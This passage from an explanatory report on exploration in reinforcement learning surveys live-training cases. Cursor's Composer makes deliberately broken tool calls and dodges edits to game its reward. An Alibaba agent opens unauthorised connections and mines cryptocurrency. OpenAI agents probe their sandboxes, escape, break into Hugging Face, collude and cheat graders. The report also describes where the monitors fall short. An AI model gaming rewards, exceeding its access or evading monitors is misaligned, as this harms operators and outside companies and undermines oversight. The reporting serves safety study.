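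A second experiment tested whether users benefit from having more such videos to watch. For four weeks, the system hid a random share of all videos from each user in one group. Different users lost different videos, so no video vanished from the platform. The experiment counted "satisfied daily active users", people who had enjoyed something they watched that day, according to a model based on satisfaction surveys. Their number fell significantly, in a roughly linear relationship with the number of discoverable videos, and the harm grew over the four weeks.

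From this, Su and colleagues infer that exploration makes users more satisfied in the long run. That is plausible but takes some extrapolation, because the second experiment shrank the collection, whereas exploration enlarges it. The researchers also warn that the benefit may level off. Each experiment tested one step in the argument, and neither measured whether the reserved slots made users more satisfied.

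Reserving slots is a crude way to explore, so the team also tried a form of Thompson sampling. The ranking model already predicted how likely a user was to finish a video. The new version drew a random score around each prediction, with a wider spread for unfamiliar pairings of user and video, and ranked videos by these scores. The team measured unfamiliarity with essentially the same formula that Tuyls and colleagues later used as a novelty bonus for language models.

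In an ordinary six-week A/B test with 0.3% of traffic in each group, positive interactions with videos less than three days old rose by 2.55%, and users responded well to 1.25% more topics. The number of satisfied users also rose, so the benefits of exploration seem to have outweighed its drawbacks within weeks. Both groups shared the same videos, so a larger collection can't explain the gain. Su and colleagues suggest that users discovered new interests and that people on this kind of platform like fresh videos anyway.

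These are the best-controlled live-system results in this section, but they come from a setting where exploration does little harm, since a bad recommendation wastes a few seconds of the user's time.

### Leaving the exploration in a simulator

Mistakes can do more damage in a tokamak, an experimental fusion reactor that confines very hot plasma with magnetic fields, because a bad command can drive the plasma into the wall. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne trained a neural network entirely in a simulator to control a tokamak's 19 magnetic coils. The agent could lose control of the simulated plasma repeatedly without damaging equipment. The trained network then controlled the real machine without further learning.

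With this approach, the agent explores in the simulator rather than on the machine, so safety depends on the simulator. During training, the researchers varied physical quantities they were unsure of and steered the agent away from conditions that the simulator modelled poorly. Any reward the agent found in those conditions might have been only a simulator error, like the errors the passive agents found when they practised in a faulty world model.

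### Training a coding model on its users

Software is easier to simulate than plasma, but a coding assistant also has to work with a person. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trained its Composer model mainly in simulated programming environments. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the user was harder to reproduce than the computer. Models that imitate users exist, but they introduce errors of their own. Cursor therefore began to train Composer on its work for real customers, which meant that when the model varied its answers, it was exploring on those customers.

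Each training cycle starts with billions of tokens from people using the current version. Cursor converts their reactions into rewards, updates the model, tests that it has not become noticeably worse, and releases it. A cycle takes about five hours, so the company can release several versions a day. This speed keeps the data fully or nearly on-policy. Jackson and colleagues say that older data would increase the chance of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. Even with fresh data, the rewards are noisy and the method needs large batches.

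In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the model's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency by 10.3%. Cursor gives no sample sizes or margins of error, so it is hard to know how much of a 2% change is noise. The tests also compared versions of the model, not amounts of exploration, so they suggest that learning from live use helped but don't identify which part of the experience mattered.

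### Attempts that never reached the training data

We can learn more about exploration from the two failures that Jackson and colleagues describe than from the A/B results. Composer often has to call a tool, for example to read a file or run a command. At first, Cursor discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so these attempts could never bring a negative reward. Composer therefore learned to make broken calls on purpose when it was likely to fail a task.

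A simplified calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a success counts as +1 and a failure as −1. On a task that the model solves 20% of the time, a genuine attempt earns an average of

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6

A discarded attempt produces no update, which here has the same effect as a reward of 0 and so is better than −0.6. On a task that the model solves 90% of the time, a genuine attempt earns 0.8 on average, so a broken call would be worse. The two options are equal at a 50% chance of success, which is consistent with the habit appearing on tasks the model was likely to fail.

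In this simple case, broken calls are missing from the data, so no update reinforces them directly. They become more common because training makes genuine attempts at hard tasks less likely, which raises the probability of other outputs, including broken calls.

The same filter can make the damage look like an improvement. Out of 100 such hard tasks, a model that always tries will solve 20 and fail 80, for a total reward of −60. If it makes a broken call on 60 of them, the filter drops those 60, leaving 8 successes and 32 failures, for a total of −24. The score improves even though users get fewer than half as many solved tasks.

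The passive agent in the tandem experiments had complete records but no control over what it tried, and it learned badly. Composer chose its own actions but also learned badly when its broken calls were left out of the records. A rule for discarding data can shape behaviour as strongly as a rule for choosing actions, because it determines which consequences the agent learns from. Cursor fixed the problem in Composer by keeping the broken calls and counting them as failures.

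Other training systems filter experience too. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report on a coding agent from Alibaba, describes a system that discards attempts if the model has changed too much since they began. This is meant to protect accuracy, and the team's earlier tests found a good balance between accuracy and speed. But a long attempt is more likely to be out of date by the time it ends, so a filter like this could favour short attempts if the limit were too tight.

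Composer's second way of exploiting its reward did not depend on discarded data. Part of the reward came from the edits it made, and it could not be penalized for code it had not written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a question. Asking is often the right thing to do, but a quirk in the reward function meant the incentive never reversed. The model's editing rate would have dropped sharply if Cursor had not noticed the trend and changed the reward.

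Jackson and colleagues argue that such reward hacking is a greater risk in live training but also more likely to be caught, because real users complain where a simulator would only record a higher score. Each attempted hack then serves as a kind of bug report. This works for hacks that annoy people, but if a model learned to earn good reactions by sounding too certain, many users would not notice, and their approval would reinforce the habit.

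### A firewall alert at Alibaba

Cursor found its problems by monitoring its model, but Alibaba learned of a more alarming one through its firewall. Alibaba's researchers were training ROME, an open-source agent that writes code and runs commands. They had to meet urgently early one morning after the firewall reported a burst of security violations from their training servers, including attempts to reach internal network resources and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

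The team first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside attacker. But the violations recurred across several runs, with no clear pattern in time. The researchers then compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with attempts in which the agent was using tools and executing code. The logs showed that the agent itself had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer and used some of the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency. The prompts contained no instruction to do either, and neither helped with the assigned tasks.

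*Let It Flow* calls these actions "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning. The logs are good evidence that the agent took the actions, but weaker evidence that reinforcement learning caused them. The paper doesn't count the incidents, compare the agent with the same model before this training, or show that mining earned any reward or became more common. Sampling alone might have produced the actions. Language models are trained on text about mining, and if an agent had a one-in-100,000 chance of trying it, we would expect about ten cases in a million attempts.

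Even that simple explanation would matter for safety. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1. Ten unusual attempts in a million can change the average reward by at most 0.00001, which is too little to see on a training curve. The curve measures success at the task, and mining uses up processor time, raises costs and creates legal risks without necessarily affecting that success. The firewall could detect the mining because it monitored something other than reward.

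After the incident, the team built training tasks with hidden hazards, such as a malicious file in a code repository, and paired them with examples of safe solutions. These tasks give the agent practice in choosing a safe action when an unsafe one is available. They can include only hazards the designers have thought of, and the team had not thought of mining until the firewall detected it.

### Probing that training rewarded at OpenAI

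Alibaba's account doesn't show training reinforcing what the agent tried, but OpenAI has published evidence of this step. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026) concerns a research model that the company never intended to release. After the model took part in a serious security incident in July, OpenAI used automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning to review records from the model's training.

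In one training run that contributed to the model, the monitors found agents probing out of bounds at a rising rate, by searching for hidden files or evaluation code, inspecting system settings and testing the limits of their tools. Training then reinforced this behaviour. In one case, an agent that had to recreate a piece of software gained access to the original, copied it into its answer and received a high reward. The agent briefly questioned in its reasoning whether this was allowed. OpenAI concludes that the reinforcement "may have contributed" to the model's later use of similar techniques.

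The caution is justified because probing could have become more common as reasoning grew longer or tasks got harder, rather than because it earned more reward. To tell these explanations apart, we would need the average reward of attempts with and without probing on the same tasks, which OpenAI has not published. The company had also tuned its monitors with hindsight to catch the kinds of behaviour seen in July. That probably made them better at detecting early signs of this incident, but they may have missed habits that have not yet caused an incident.

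Agents that were supposed to work alone also messaged each other more often as a training run progressed. OpenAI believes they began doing this by generalising from other tasks, where it had trained agents to cooperate. If so, training on permitted cooperation was enough to make agents try it where it was forbidden, and reward could then strengthen the behaviour.

### The July intrusion happened in evaluations

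The intrusion happened while OpenAI was testing its models' ability to exploit software flaws, not during training. The tests had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's released products. Agents got out of their isolated environments, reached the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many were looking for answers to their test questions.

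Evaluations do not update the model, so it could not have learned this behaviour during these tests. The agents were acting on a fixed policy. Earlier training may have inclined that policy towards probing, but the agents' behaviour could also depend heavily on the situation.

The situation in July was unusual because none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the main test, and some of these may have had no solution. These 198 made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those the agents discussed with each other. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other task. As with Composer's broken calls, the trouble was concentrated where the intended approach rarely or never worked.

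The agents also misjudged the grader. Most had obtained the right answers by cheating, but they believed the grader would check how they had found them, so they continued attacking Hugging Face for days. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, and the extra effort did not raise their scores. The rewards on offer do not easily explain this behavior. It looks more like the reasoning about graders that Schoen and Nitishinskaya found increasing during o3's training, applied here to a check that the agents had only imagined.

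Communication also changed how far a single discovery could spread. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, on an outside review of the incident. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were involved and that within four hours they had a cheat that worked across the whole test.

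Suppose each of 1,200 isolated agents has a 0.1% chance of finding some exploit. On average, about one will find and use it. There is a 70% chance that at least one finds it, and if the agents can share what they find, all of them can then use it. Unlike the rare strategies in the earlier growth models, a shared discovery could spread in hours without any change to the agents' underlying model.

In one follow-up test, OpenAI measured how often a model would compromise infrastructure in this kind of evaluation. The rate could drop more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that surround it in ChatGPT, so whatever it had learned from being rewarded for probing did not produce the same behaviour in every setting.

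### What the reports can establish

Outside reviewers have confirmed only part of OpenAI's account. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, they spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment for the assessment. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not cover the earlier episodes in training, so only OpenAI's own statements support the finding that training had rewarded probing.

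Neither Alibaba nor OpenAI has reported a control group. Researchers could run a controlled experiment by training two copies of a model from the same starting point, rewarding successful probing in only one, and then giving both the same difficult evaluation. Composer's broken tool calls suggest that if the researchers simply deleted the other copy's attempts that involved probing, probing would become a way to avoid a penalty on tasks that the model usually failed. They would need to keep those attempts and score them as failures.

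Companies also choose which cases to publish, and they may prefer ones they understand and have already fixed. Transluce, an independent research group, reported signs that OpenAI agents had tried to break into a US Department of Education website and a cryptocurrency exchange. OpenAI had confirmed neither attempt by late September. We therefore can't use published incidents to determine how often such behaviour occurs or which company's models are worst.

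Incident reports are still useful because they describe events that the simulators discussed earlier could not have produced. Montezuma's Revenge contains nothing of value outside the game, whereas a training server has processors that can be used to earn money. In OpenAI's systems, a message left by one agent survived the reset and was still there for the next, so supposedly separate attempts became linked. Proofs that assume a fresh start after each attempt also don't account for the effects on a company whose computers the agent broke into during an attempt.

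### Two pauses in training

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company meant to release. OpenAI paused because of the July incident and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity ability. After the pause, the largest planned training run stayed on hold while smaller runs tested whether the new safeguards worked.

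OpenAI extended automated monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its stronger models use tools. If an alert suggests that an agent has crossed a critical security boundary, staff should stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. In retrospective tests, the current system would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face in July, but OpenAI had not been running its monitors on those evaluations. The agents' activity was instead discovered through a security alert, as at Alibaba.

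OpenAI also added graders that give credit to a model for correctly recognising a broken or impossible task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This addresses the unsolved tasks directly, since an agent with no acceptable way to succeed can now earn credit without continuing to probe. Composer's clarifying questions show how this could go wrong, however. If a grader can't distinguish impossible tasks from hard ones, it may teach a model to give up on hard tasks too.

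The first set of measures did not prevent another escape. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, reports that on 20 September an agent without permission to use the internet sent questions to a public chatbot during a test of information searching. It was the first such case OpenAI had disclosed since announcing the new safeguards. The company stopped running its most capable models and paused their training again. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* adds that OpenAI expected to have to "hit pause" again as the technology developed.

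Training resumed on 1 October, less than a week after the announcement, with tighter security and no internet access. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their own restricted environments. This was the same kind of exploration that had caused the trouble, but OpenAI had set it up deliberately, with people ready to act on the results. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed, as well as one in a data-compression tool that many other companies use.

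By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. In a separate pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in the company's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but BNN Bloomberg reports that they had not verified the fixes.
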